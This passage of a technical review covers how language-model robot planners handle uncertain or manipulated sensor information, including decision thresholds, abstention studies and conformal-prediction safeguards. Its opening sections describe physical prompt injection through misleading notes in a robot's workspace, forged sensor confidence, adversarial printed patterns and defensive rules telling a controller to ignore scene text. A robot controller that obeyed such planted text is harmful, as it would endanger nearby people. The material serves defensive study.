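Defences worked much better in a test with photographs of a real robot's workspace. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, asked three models to plan how to sort objects into baskets while a misleading note lay in the workspace. No robot carried out the plans. The table shows how often the plan matched what the note was meant to cause.

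| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second call to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Software that covers all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning probably worked better here because the user's command was enough to complete the task, so the model could safely ignore every word in the image. In the location test, it had to decide which words to trust. Covering the text was the most effective defence, but it would stop a robot from reading medicine labels or door numbers.

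If a separate model describes the scene to the controller, the description may not show that a phrase came from a sign. It would help to put such text in its own field, for example "Text visible on sign: ...", and to tell the controller that this field never contains commands. None of these studies measured how well that works.

### Forged confidence

A sensor's confidence score or standard deviation usually arrives through the same channel as its reading, so a fault or attacker that can change the reading can often change the stated uncertainty too.

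Suppose the camera's channel reports 6.0 metres with a false standard deviation of 0.01. Inverse-variance fusion would then weight the camera far more heavily than the lidar and return 5.98 metres with a standard deviation of 0.01. The disagreement test would catch this, because the ratio is almost 400.

An attacker could get a forged reading past the test by giving it a large stated error, but fusion would then give the reading little weight. If the lidar reading is genuine and its stated error is correct, a single forged reading that passes the 95% test can't move the fused distance by more than 1.96 times the lidar's standard deviation, or about 0.2 metres. This protection depends on comparing the sensors directly. If software compares each reading only with a prediction based on earlier forged readings, a new forged reading may agree with the prediction.

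No such limit applies to how far a language model will follow the text "doorway clear, confidence 0.99". The score can mislead even if nobody forged it, as the overconfident small model in Ferdous's low-light test showed.

Software should therefore take each source's reliability from test records for that source. If a camera has never achieved a standard deviation below 0.4 metres in tests, the software can reject any smaller value that the camera's channel reports. If a source has no test records, stating "reliability unknown" is more honest than repeating the source's own score. The records also need protection, since anyone who can edit them can forge the confidence of every sensor.

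### Checking the camera against the robot's joints

A robot can also check its camera against an independent measurement. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) applies this check to models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. Some printed patterns make these models misperceive the position of the robot's arm but don't affect the sensors in its joints.

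The researchers' software uses the joint angles and the camera's known position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then uses the model's internal image features to estimate where the model locates the arm. If the two locations are too far apart, the software reports an attack and stops the model from using the parts of the image that contribute most to the mismatch.

On a real robot arm, the model completed 19 of 20 trials without an attack and 5 of 20 with one. In another 20 trials with an attack, the software detected every attack and the arm completed 16 trials. In simulation, patterns designed to evade detection were less effective at disrupting the robot.

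The check depends on accurate joint sensors, and it can detect only attacks that change how the model perceives the robot itself. If a misleading label makes the model mistake one object for another, the arm still appears where it should, so the check misses the attack.

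## Whether models act more carefully when told of doubt

An observation message that correctly states a 16.5% chance that a person is in the doorway helps only if it changes what the controller does. The right action depends on the consequences of each possible mistake, so any definition of careful behaviour has to start with those consequences.

### The probability at which to slow down

In the doorway example, suppose that slowing down costs 1 unit and a collision costs 200. Assume that a robot at full speed always hits a person in the doorway, and that a slow robot never does. If p is the probability of a person, full speed has an expected cost of 200 × p, so the robot should slow down whenever

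p > 1 / 200 = 0.5%.

| Reports | Chance of a person | Expected cost of full speed | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar detectors: person | 94% | 188 | Slow down |
| Camera detector: person; no lidar data | 64% | 128 | Slow down |
| Camera detector: person; lidar detector: nobody | 16.5% | 33 | Slow down |
| Camera and lidar detectors: nobody | 0.3% | 0.5 | Full speed |

Only the last reading permits full speed. US intelligence analysts would call a 16.5% chance "very unlikely", yet it is 33 times the threshold. A report of nobody from one detector isn't enough either, because the chance that someone is there is still 2.3% after a camera report and 1.2% after a lidar report.

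The permission also expires quickly. If people come and go at the rate in the earlier example, the chance of a person rises from 0.26% to 0.5% within a quarter of a second. The robot would need a new scan about four times a second, which is faster than most language models can reply.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the general rule for a choice between acting and holding back. Acting is cheaper when the probability is at least

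cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of wrongly holding back).

In the doorway case, "acting" means slowing down. The penalty for slowing needlessly is 1, and the penalty for wrongly keeping up speed is 199 higher than the penalty for slowing would have been, so the rule again gives 1 / 200.

A robot can also be too careful. The next table compares four rules for a robot whose two detectors have a clear view on every pass.

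| Rule | Passes on which it slows | Passes on which it slows needlessly | Average cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never slow down | 0% | 0% | 20.0 |
| Slow down if a person is more likely than not | 8% | Under 1% | 5.7 |
| Slow down if the chance exceeds 0.5% | 23% | 13% | 0.6 |
| Always slow down | 100% | 90% | 1.0 |

Acting on the more probable answer leads to about nine times as much loss as using the threshold, and is much worse than always driving slowly. But always driving slowly still leads to about 60% more loss than necessary.

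Even the best rule in the table leads to a collision on one pass in 500, when both detectors miss a person. A designer who finds that unacceptable should assign a higher penalty to a collision. If the penalty is above about 390 units, a robot with these two detectors should always slow down.

### Looking again, asking and refusing

Slowing down lets the robot continue with its task. Looking again takes time, and is only worthwhile if the result could change the decision. Suppose that after the conflicting reports, the robot could take a second, independent lidar reading. If this reading found nobody, the chance of a person would fall from 16.5% to 2.1%, which is still high enough that the robot would have to slow down. It therefore shouldn't spend time on the reading.

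If the robot could move to a spot with a better view, where its detector is right 99% of the time, a report that nobody is there would reduce the chance of a person being there to 0.2%, and the robot could drive on at full speed. The expected loss after that look would be about 0.5, compared with 1 for slowing down immediately, so moving is worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than about 0.5.

Asking makes sense when a person knows something that the sensors can't provide, such as which of two cans the user wants. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) found in experiments that people asked more clarifying questions when they were less certain, especially when giving a full answer without asking had a large downside. Refusing ends the task, so it makes sense when no available action is safe enough.

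*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns a cost to each of these choices for robots that receive spoken or written instructions. The doubt is about the instruction rather than the sensors.

| Action | Instruction is clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, these penalties imply that the robot should carry it out when it is more than 95% likely to be clear, refuse when it is less than 40% likely to be clear, and ask in between. The numbers reflect a preference, and an operator can change them.

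Derner tested three small models on text descriptions of household robots. Software that applied the loss table to calibrated probabilities had an average loss of 0.28 per instruction. The alternatives, including a prompt that told the model about the losses in the table, averaged 0.57 to 0.83.

### A test with uncertain scenes

The closest direct test of the main question is a paper on human-robot interaction published in August 2026. A language model chose among detected objects using scene descriptions that included confidence estimates, the reliability of each attribute and spatial uncertainty. The comparison system also used a language model to match objects but ignored reliability. According to the abstract, the system given uncertainty information made much more robust decisions when uncertainty was medium or high, and it took fewer overconfident actions that could affect safety. The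 abstract gives no figures and doesn't mention a robot carrying out the choices.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that stating doubt is enough. The better system also gave the model a scoring procedure for combining the reliability information. The improvement could have come from the extra information, the procedure or both.

### Whether models use stated probabilities and costs

Several text-only tests from 2026 separate these parts more clearly. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan. The prompt included a rule and its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

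All eight models responded to the stated accuracy, passing on fewer cases as it rose. But the accuracy at which they switched to acting in most cases varied widely. GPT-5-mini acted in half of the cases at a stated accuracy of about 53%, while a straight line fitted to Llama 3.3 70B's choices suggests that it would still have passed on more than half at 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold. Replacing one model with another could therefore make a robot act much more readily on the same observation message.

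The researchers then told two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as passing the case on. At that ratio, a model should act only if the accuracy is at least 75%. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower expected loss.

| Prompt and setting | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
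| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The models couldn't know that the threshold was 75% when they weren't told the costs, so the low scores in those rows aren't really mistakes. The last row is more worrying because, even with all the information and time to reason, Qwen chose wrongly in about one case in five and GPT-5-mini in one in eight. If a collision were 200 times as bad as slowing down, going ahead would require a 99.5% chance that the doorway is clear, which is much further than 75% from these models' usual thresholds.

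Training worked much better than prompting. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on worked calculations of the expected cost, it chose correctly in almost every case, including on a type of decision that wasn't in its training data. When they removed the stated accuracy, the trained model made up figures and its score fell to about 84%.

Yamin and colleagues tested six small models on decisions in 20 areas, including medicine and equipment failure. Each model first estimated a probability from the evidence alone. It later received the same evidence with the costs and gave a probability and a decision.

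When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 5% to 8% for three of the larger models, but 15% to 50% of the smaller models' decisions were still contradictory. Adding the costs also moved the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, although the evidence hadn't changed. It therefore seems safer for software to calculate the probability before the model reads about the costs.

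When answering directly, the models also correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing from the prompt in only 11% to 43% of cases. If a message gives the chance that a person is present but no costs, a model may therefore make a confident decision based on costs it has assumed.

### Offering a cautious option is not enough

A robot may become more cautious just because the prompt lists "wait" among its actions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. Moon gave factual questions to 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and prompted each model to answer only if its chance of being right was above a threshold.

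At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions. After Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them decline more often, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording of the options and hardly at all to the threshold.

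Poor self-knowledge doesn't explain this result. In another test, Moon supplied the probability that the answer was right, so the model only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. A model that followed the rule but switched gradually could score about 0.22.

Results for larger models are mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) called the leading models it tested "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers. Moon describes a study in which four leading models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at high thresholds they still scored worse than if they had declined every question. GPT-5-mini improved when penalties were stated, which suggests that reasoning helps, but nobody appears to have repeated Moon's comparison of two numbers on the strongest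 models of late 2026.

### Knowing something and acting on it

A fast controller has little time to reason, so its first response matters. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied such responses in games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chose action A or B against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The prompt listed the payoffs and the opponent's past moves, and the model had to reply with one letter.

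The researchers trained a simple statistical model to estimate the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activity. Choosing the best action for that estimate would have earned more than the language model's own choices in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. The estimate may include information that the language model never used as a belief, but the same gap appeared with the beliefs that the models stated in words. Other models had similarly adopted puzzle solutions that they could recognise as wrong.

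Putting the estimate in the prompt changed the models' actions considerably but didn't consistently improve their payoffs. If this carries over to robots, a designer can't assume that a controller uses a stated probability well just because the number changes its behaviour.

Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best action, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but they were much less likely to choose B when B was best. Stating the estimate in the prompt reduced this bias. A robot whose prompt lists "A: drive" and "B: wait" could easily be more likely to drive than one with the letters swapped.

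The gap was smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. A robot may have more than three actions to choose from, such as driving, slowing down, looking again, asking or stopping.

### Committing to a plan before seeing the rooms

Doubt also affects how far ahead a robot should plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a text simulation with nine rooms. The model knew which room held a coin but not how the rooms were connected. Cautious planners were told to use only connections they had observed. Bold planners had to guess the missing connections and plan the whole route. Some bold planners also received statistics, such as one room being directly east of another 86% of the time.

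Nearly every planner found the coin. The table shows averages for three models on 100 problems.

| Planner | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Bold, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Bold, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Bold planning with statistics saved 1.8 model calls but added 1.5 failed attempts, so it is worthwhile only if a failed attempt is less bad than about 1.2 extra model calls. Without statistics, the limit is about 0.2 calls. Driving into a wall will usually be far worse than that, so the cautious planner is the better choice for most physical robots.

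The cautious planners almost never relied on a connection they hadn't observed. Models can evidently follow a simple rule about what to treat as known, but these planners were never given the statistics that might have led them to break it.

In another version, the models wrote their assumptions in PDDL, a formal planning language, and conventional software calculated the route. The higher a connection's stated probability, the more often the models wrote it down as true. Huang and colleagues conclude that models treat such statistics almost as facts. But the bold models had instructions to fill every gap, and they could only list a connection in the files or leave it out, with no way to record an 83% chance.

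Gemini 3 Flash provides better evidence of overreliance. It sometimes went back to assuming that a probable connection existed after observing that it didn't. With the statistics, it made 0.79 failed attempts per problem that contradicted known facts, up from 0.47 without them. The other two models showed no such increase. A robot told that "this doorway is usually clear" could similarly treat the doorway as clear after its camera has detected a person there. The statistics were accurate in every test, so the damage from wrong ones is unknown.

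### Whether reasoning models refuse unsafe routes

*Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared two models as route planners for a four-legged robot. In workshops, 226 students wrote instructions for visiting three checkpoints on a grid with obstacles. Both models received the same instructions and could reply with a failure message instead of a route. Software checked the routes in simulation.

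| Result | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, no reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct route | 22.0% | 51.5% |
| Route with a collision | 61.0% | 31.7% |
| Refusal | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The reasoning model planned much safer routes, but it was also larger and newer, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. It refused 5% of the time and returned a faulty route 43% of the time, which only weakly supports Dicke's description of it as preferring to refuse rather than plan an unsafe route. On the hardest task, which had four checkpoints and stricter rules, refusals rose to 15.9%, but 62% of its answers were still faulty routes.

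The model's reasoning often contained signs of trouble that didn't lead to a refusal. On the hardest task, it succeeded in 95% of runs in which its reasoning had no phrases such as "I made a mistake", 58% of runs with one, and 7% of runs with three. Longer reasoning has more room for these phrases, so they may not cause the failures, but software could still treat them as a warning.

The prompt gave the exact position of every obstacle. The study therefore measures whether models avoid known dangers, and it can't show how they respond to uncertain sensor reports.

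### When worse observations raise the success rate

A robot given bad information can succeed more often for reasons unrelated to how well it handles uncertainty. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had OpenAI's o1 model control a real robot arm to open a mechanical puzzle. The puzzle has four moving parts, and the position of one can lock another. The model had to work out which parts lock which by trying to move them, with at most 20 attempts.

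The model received either camera images, camera images with depth, or an exact text description of the parts' positions. It solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials with each type of input. It reached that total after 11 steps with camera images alone and 15 with the text description, even though it misread the result of an action 22% of the time with images and only 5% with text. Ten trials per condition are too few to establish a difference in speed.

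Zenkri and Brock then ran 210 trials in simulation with GPT-4o. After each action, the software reversed the reported outcome with a fixed probability, so a part that had moved could be reported as not having moved. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23% of trials. With 40% of reports reversed, it solved the puzzle in roughly two-thirds of trials, about 2.85 times as often. At higher error rates, its performance declined.

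A report that is wrong 40% of the time has a likelihood ratio of only 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, compared with 16 for the doorway camera's report of a person. It gives so little information about the puzzle that information can't explain why GPT-4o did better. GPT-4o often got stuck repeating the same series of actions, and the false reports probably helped by interrupting the repetition. Trials with such loops were about 26% less common at the 40% error rate, and trials with loops were generally less successful.

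The noise was compensating for another weakness in GPT-4o, so the success rate alone would wrongly suggest that the model handles noisy sensors well. A steady success rate can be just as misleading, because a controller that ignored its sensors would do equally well at every noise level. For example, a delivery robot that always stopped at the doorway would never hit anyone, however bad its camera was.

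GPT-4o also received no warning that the reports could be wrong. The experiment therefore shows how the model behaves when errors are hidden, and the model might behave differently if told the error rate.

### What happened on a physical robot

In trials by Lima and colleagues, a real robot moved objects between three tables and made both careful and careless decisions. The trials were demonstrations without success rates, and the model received yes-or-no facts instead of probabilities.

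One rule barred the robot from placing anything on a table it hadn't inspected. The robot had to move a box containing a multimeter to another table, but inspecting a table while holding the full box would tip the box over. The model planned correctly, inspecting the destination table before fetching the box.

In other runs, the robot sometimes put objects down without checking for free space, although its prompt told it to check. During one long task, it placed a box using an old view of the table, which worked only because there was plenty of room. Later in the same task, it returned to another table to make sure nothing was left there, because its information might be out of date. That check was reasonable but turned out to be unnecessary, although the unchecked placement had been riskier.

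A warning didn't always change the model's choice either. In one case, a user asked for a tool to drive screws, and the prompt included a warning that the screwdriver was harder to grasp than the power drill. The model chose the screwdriver because it was lighter. The arm's planned movement would have hit the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop. The model then checked for events, recognised that the arm couldn't move, and waited until the user released the stop.

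The model received information about such events only by calling a function between actions. It called this function irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession, and repeated changes to the prompt didn't fix this. In simulated farm trials, the controller sent the robot back to the charger after the battery state changed to "low". But if the battery ran low just after the robot set off, the robot could keep driving away from the charger until it reached its destination.

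## Enforcing caution outside the language model

A few lines of software could have sent the farm robot back to its charger when the battery ran low, whether or not the language model had checked the battery. The designs below treat uncertainty the same way, using a rule outside the model to determine when the robot may act and when it must ask, look again or stop. Most of these rules still use numbers from a language model, so the protection they give depends partly on how reliable those numbers are.

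### Two bowls and a microwave

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early design that several later ones build on. KnowNo mostly used PaLM 2, a Google model from the same year. In the paper's main example, a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then has to name the correct option by its letter, and the software reads how much probability the model gives each letter. These are the scores of the four written options:

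| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 |
| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 |
| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 |

The software keeps every option that scores at least 0.21. Two remain, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If only one had remained, the robot would have carried it out without asking.

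The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses scores to select a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The designer collects example scenarios, labels the right option in each, and records the score the model gave it. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

Suppose the set should contain the right option 85% of the time. The software ranks the 400 recorded scores from highest to lowest and takes the one in position

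401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341,

as the threshold. If a new scenario comes from the same distribution as the examples, its right option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore passes the threshold with a probability of at least 341/401, just over 85%.

This works even if the model's scores are poor, because a worse model leads to a lower threshold, larger sets and more questions. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E. With KnowNo it still reached the 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM 2.

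An unlucky set of examples can still produce a bad threshold, so to be 99% sure of at least 85% with 400 examples, the software has to aim for about 89%. For tasks with several steps, it records the lowest score that the right option received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo on two real robots:

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
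|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Single tasks in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |

Without help, the plans were correct in 41% and 62% of trials. KnowNo reached its targets, but the sorting robot asked a question in nearly every trial. *CoFineLLM* (2025) notes that help rates can become too high to be practical when designers add conformal prediction to an already trained model. It instead includes the calibration step in training, which reduced the number of questions.

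### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo's guarantee covers the planner's choice, provided that the scene description is right, the robot can carry out the action and the person answers correctly. In the kitchen, the robot often failed to carry out the action, which is why 87% of plans but only 76% of tasks succeeded. In the sorting test, the detector used for the scene description had trouble telling peanut butter from a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues avoided putting such items in the same scenario.

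If an observation message wrongly reports that the doorway is clear, "drive" may be the only option above the threshold, and the robot will drive without asking. A designer could include such errors in the calibration by running the real detectors on the calibration scenarios and labelling the right action by what was actually there. The guarantee would then cover perception errors too, but the robot would ask more questions, and the person answering would need to be able to see the doorway.

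A second problem is that the guarantee is an average over all scenarios. A person stands in our doorway on 10% of passes, so a robot that always drives makes the right choice on 90% of them. It would meet an 85% target even though it hits every person in the doorway. To prevent this, the designer can calibrate separately on passes with a person. If the set must include "wait" on 99.5% of those passes, the designer needs at least 199 examples of them, or about 2,000 recorded passes in all.

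A conformal planner's guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration examples. In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) detect unfamiliar tasks by training one network, on known tasks only, to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. The imitation is usually worse on unfamiliar tasks, so a large error suggests that a task is unfamiliar. They combine this error with estimates of how clear the instruction is and how likely the plan is to succeed, and use the combined score to decide whether the robot proceeds, halts or asks. In kitchen and tabletop tests, this score matched actual outcomes better than earlier methods. The familiarity check may be the most useful part for a conformal planner, because it could show when the guarantee no longer applies.

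Despite these limits, the method is popular because it's easy to add. *CPNav* (2026), which studies robots that search for objects in unfamiliar buildings, notes that the method needs no retraining and no access to a model's weights. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies it to a vision-language model that checks the actions a robot is about to take. Its calibration penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option, so the robot asks about all the plausible ones instead of guessing what the user meant.

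### Multiplying by feasibility

KnowNo's score measures which action the model thinks is right, but the model may prefer an action that is impossible or dangerous in this room. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, multiply the score of each option by an estimate of its feasibility, which they calculate in three ways:

- The software gives the option 1 if every object it mentions is in the detected list, and 0 otherwise.
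- A vision-language detector searches the camera image for each object in the option, and the software averages the probabilities.
- The language model judges whether the action is possible and safe, and the software reads the probability of "True".

Suppose the third method gives the plastic bowl 0.9 and the metal bowl 0.1. Their scores become 0.44 × 0.9 = 0.40 and 0.41 × 0.1 = 0.04. With the old threshold of 0.21, only the plastic bowl would remain, so the robot wouldn't need to ask. In practice, the designer would have to recalibrate the threshold for the new scores.

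Mullen and Manocha tested LAP with GPT-4 on KnowNo's tasks. It reduced the help rate by more than 33% at a 70% success rate on a real TurtleBot, and by more than 70% at a 60% success rate in simulation. These comparisons cover many thresholds, so they show a better trade-off between success and asking for help but don't provide a guarantee.

Only the second method uses the detector's uncertainty, and averaging the probabilities of the objects an action needs is rather crude. If two independent objects have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, but the chance that both are present is 0.09. The detector's scores may also need calibration first. On the TurtleBot, the best version combined the first and third methods, so its gain doesn't show that detector probabilities help. The first method can make things worse, because it removes the right action when the detector misses the right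 bowl.

### Two designs for driving

SafePath's prompt gives positions without their errors, and its software uses conformal prediction to filter driving paths. One language model proposes several paths, a second scores each one, and the software removes the weakest using a threshold calibrated on 5,000 examples. If the remaining paths are similar enough, the software chooses the one that meets the fewest other road users at their predicted positions. Otherwise, it hands control to a person.

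With a 90% target, raising the required similarity from 0.85 to 0.95 increased handovers from 0% to 35%. Doula and colleagues used 0.85 for their main results, so those results included no handovers. On recorded city drives, the average collision rate was 0.44% for the first model alone, 0.20% with the collision check and 0.13% with the conformal filter as well. In ten simulated sequences, SafePath succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 73% for an earlier language-model planner.

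The filter therefore seems useful, but its safety guarantee is weaker than Doula and colleagues state. Conformal prediction only ensures that the set contains a safe path at the target rate. The software might choose a different path from the set, so their claim that the chosen path is safe at that rate doesn't follow. They measure similarity by comparing text representations of the paths, which may hardly change when a path moves a metre closer to a cyclist. In their coverage test, they added the recorded human path to the candidates, so the test didn't include cases in which the first model proposed nothing suitable. The collision check depends on predicted positions, and the method doesn't account for errors in them.

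*UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to decide what information reaches the model. Connected cars first broadcast their position and velocity. Each car then selects others that are within 50 metres and heading towards its own goal. The selected cars send it text descriptions of the objects they have detected, with calibrated confidence scores. If two cars detect the same object, the software keeps the higher score. A vision-language model, usually GPT-4o, reads the result and chooses a manoeuvre.

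They tested this on simulated merges, junctions and blocked views. The driving score combines progress, rule-following and comfort.

| Version | Driving score | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 48.9% | None |
| Messages from all cars, not fused | 52.4% | 89 KB |
| Messages from all cars, fused | 78.8% | 89 KB |
| Messages from selected cars, fused | 80.3% | 33 KB |

Almost all of the improvement came from fusing the detections before the model read them. Selecting the senders mainly reduced the amount of data sent. Sending images as well lowered the score to 69.5%, perhaps because the model confused the different views.

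As in Salanova and colleagues' object map, a second view can never lower the score of a false detection. UNCAP also excludes information that doesn't raise the model's confidence in its plan. Taken literally, this rule would discard a warning that the lane is blocked, because the warning lowers confidence in "merge now". In the tests, cars did delay merging when others reported a fast vehicle, so such warnings evidently got through. But a filter for safety messages should keep any that could change the plan, whether they raise or lower the model's confidence.

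Bhatt and colleagues couldn't calculate GPT-5's confidence in its plan because the model's interface didn't provide token probabilities. KnowNo and SafePath also need these probabilities, so designers who want to use such a method have to check that their model provides them.

### Plans that work in several possible worlds

A robot can sometimes act without resolving an uncertain fact by choosing a plan that works whether or not the fact is true. *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) presents a planner for this. GPT-4.1 is given the camera image and asked about each relevant fact, such as whether the cabinet is open, and it answers "true", "false" or "null". The software turns the probabilities of these words into a probability for the fact. If "null" is the most likely answer, the software treats the image as uninformative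 and keeps its earlier probability.

The software then lists the most likely states of the world until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. A conventional planner looks for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state on the list.

In one simulated home, the robot had to put a bowl in the sink, but the bowl was in a closed cabinet. A vision-language model that planned directly from the images kept trying to walk to the bowl and grasp it. Azran and colleagues' planner opened the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside. In another task, a radio behind the gripper made it look as if the robot was already holding a book. The planner accounted for both possibilities and went to fetch the book in case the gripper was empty. Azran and colleagues describe these examples without giving success rates, so it's unclear how often the method helps.

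The threshold again has to match how harmful a mistake would be. In the doorway example with conflicting reports, "clear" has a probability of 83.5%. With a threshold of 80%, the list contains only that state and the robot drives at full speed. With a threshold of 90%, the list contains both states, so the robot needs a plan that is safe even if someone is there. The collision penalty in the previous section would require a threshold of 99.5%.

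Two details would worry me less in a kitchen than near people.

If no plan works for every state on the list, the software lowers the threshold until one does, which makes the robot less cautious when caution is hardest. Near people, the robot should stop or ask instead. The software also treats each new image as independent evidence. If the robot looks at the same misleading view five times and the model assigns a probability of 70% to the wrong answer each time, the belief in that answer rises from 50% to almost 99%.

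### Looking until confidence is high enough

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025), the planner can gather more information before acting. A trained network, not a language model, estimates the probability of relations such as "block A is on block B". The planner treats a relation as true if its probability is above 0.7 and false if it is below 0.3. If the probability of a relation that matters for the plan is between these thresholds, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, and the network estimates the probability again.

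In simulation, the robot succeeded in 94%, 90% and 88% of trials on three stacking tasks, with 50 trials each. Gathering information accounted for 4.7 to 10 percentage points of these success rates, depending on the task. Planning took at most 15 milliseconds, so the robot could replan many times a second.

Each look reduced the remaining uncertainty by about 29% on average. At that rate, two looks would reduce an uncertainty of 50% to below 30%, but getting below the 0.5% limit for the doorway would take 14. Wu and Yu expect later looks to help less, and a camera that moves closer to a trolley still can't see the person behind it. The software therefore needs a limit on the number of looks and a safe action to take when it reaches that limit.

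### Execute, clarify or reject

Asking for clarification doesn't help if the requested object doesn't exist. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, therefore separate three responses. GPT-5.4-mini reads an instruction and a map of the home, and gives three scores from 0 to 1: a for ambiguity, h for objects that aren't on the map, and c for contradictions, such as a refrigerator in the bedroom. Software combines them into an overall risk,

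R = 0.3a + 0.4h + 0.3c,

and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. Reject if h is above 0.8 or c is above 0.85.
2. Clarify if a is above 0.4.
3. Execute if R is at most 0.3.
4. Clarify if R is at most 0.7.
5. Reject otherwise.

They tested the rule on 206 written instructions for a simulated flat, without a robot. The table shows how often the rule chose the right response, compared with the same model planning directly from a simplified map.

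| Instruction | Total | Model alone | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be carried out | 95 | 90 | 75 |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 32 | 36 |
| Names a missing object | 40 | 27 | 33 |
| Contradicts the map | 30 | 26 | 29 |
| All | 206 | 175 | 173 |

The rule handled 13 more problematic instructions correctly but held back 15 more good ones. If each of those 13 would otherwise have led to a wrong action, the rule is worthwhile once a wrong action is about 1.2 times as bad as a needless interruption. Some errors were only mix-ups between asking and rejecting, so the break-even point is probably higher. For missing objects, a version of the model that could look things up on the map did better than the rule, getting 37 of 40 correct.

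The test assumes that the map is complete and correct. To apply the first rule on a real robot, the software would need to know which rooms the robot has searched.

### Should the model or the rule decide?

The best argument for leaving the decision to the model is that it can judge which unknowns matter for a new task. A designer can write a rule for people in doorways, but probably won't foresee a user saying that a child is playing behind the sofa or that the box contains a full fish tank. LAP shows this on a small scale. Its detector-based estimate only covers whether the metal bowl is there, while the language model can recognise that the bowl doesn't belong in a microwave.

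However, an engineer can verify a fixed limit without running the robot. Simple arithmetic reveals two flaws in Sobczak and colleagues' rule, for example. After the first two checks, R can be at most 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.695, so the fifth rule never applies. More seriously, an instruction with a missing-object score of 0.75 and no other risk has an R of exactly 0.3, and the robot would carry it out. An engineer can fix both flaws before the robot runs. A prompt that tells the model to be careful can't be checked this way, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that a different model can respond differently to the same stated doubt.

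Verification can show that the software always slows the robot when the stated chance that a person is present exceeds 0.5%, but it can't show that the stated chance is right. A rule also doesn't protect against hazards it leaves out.

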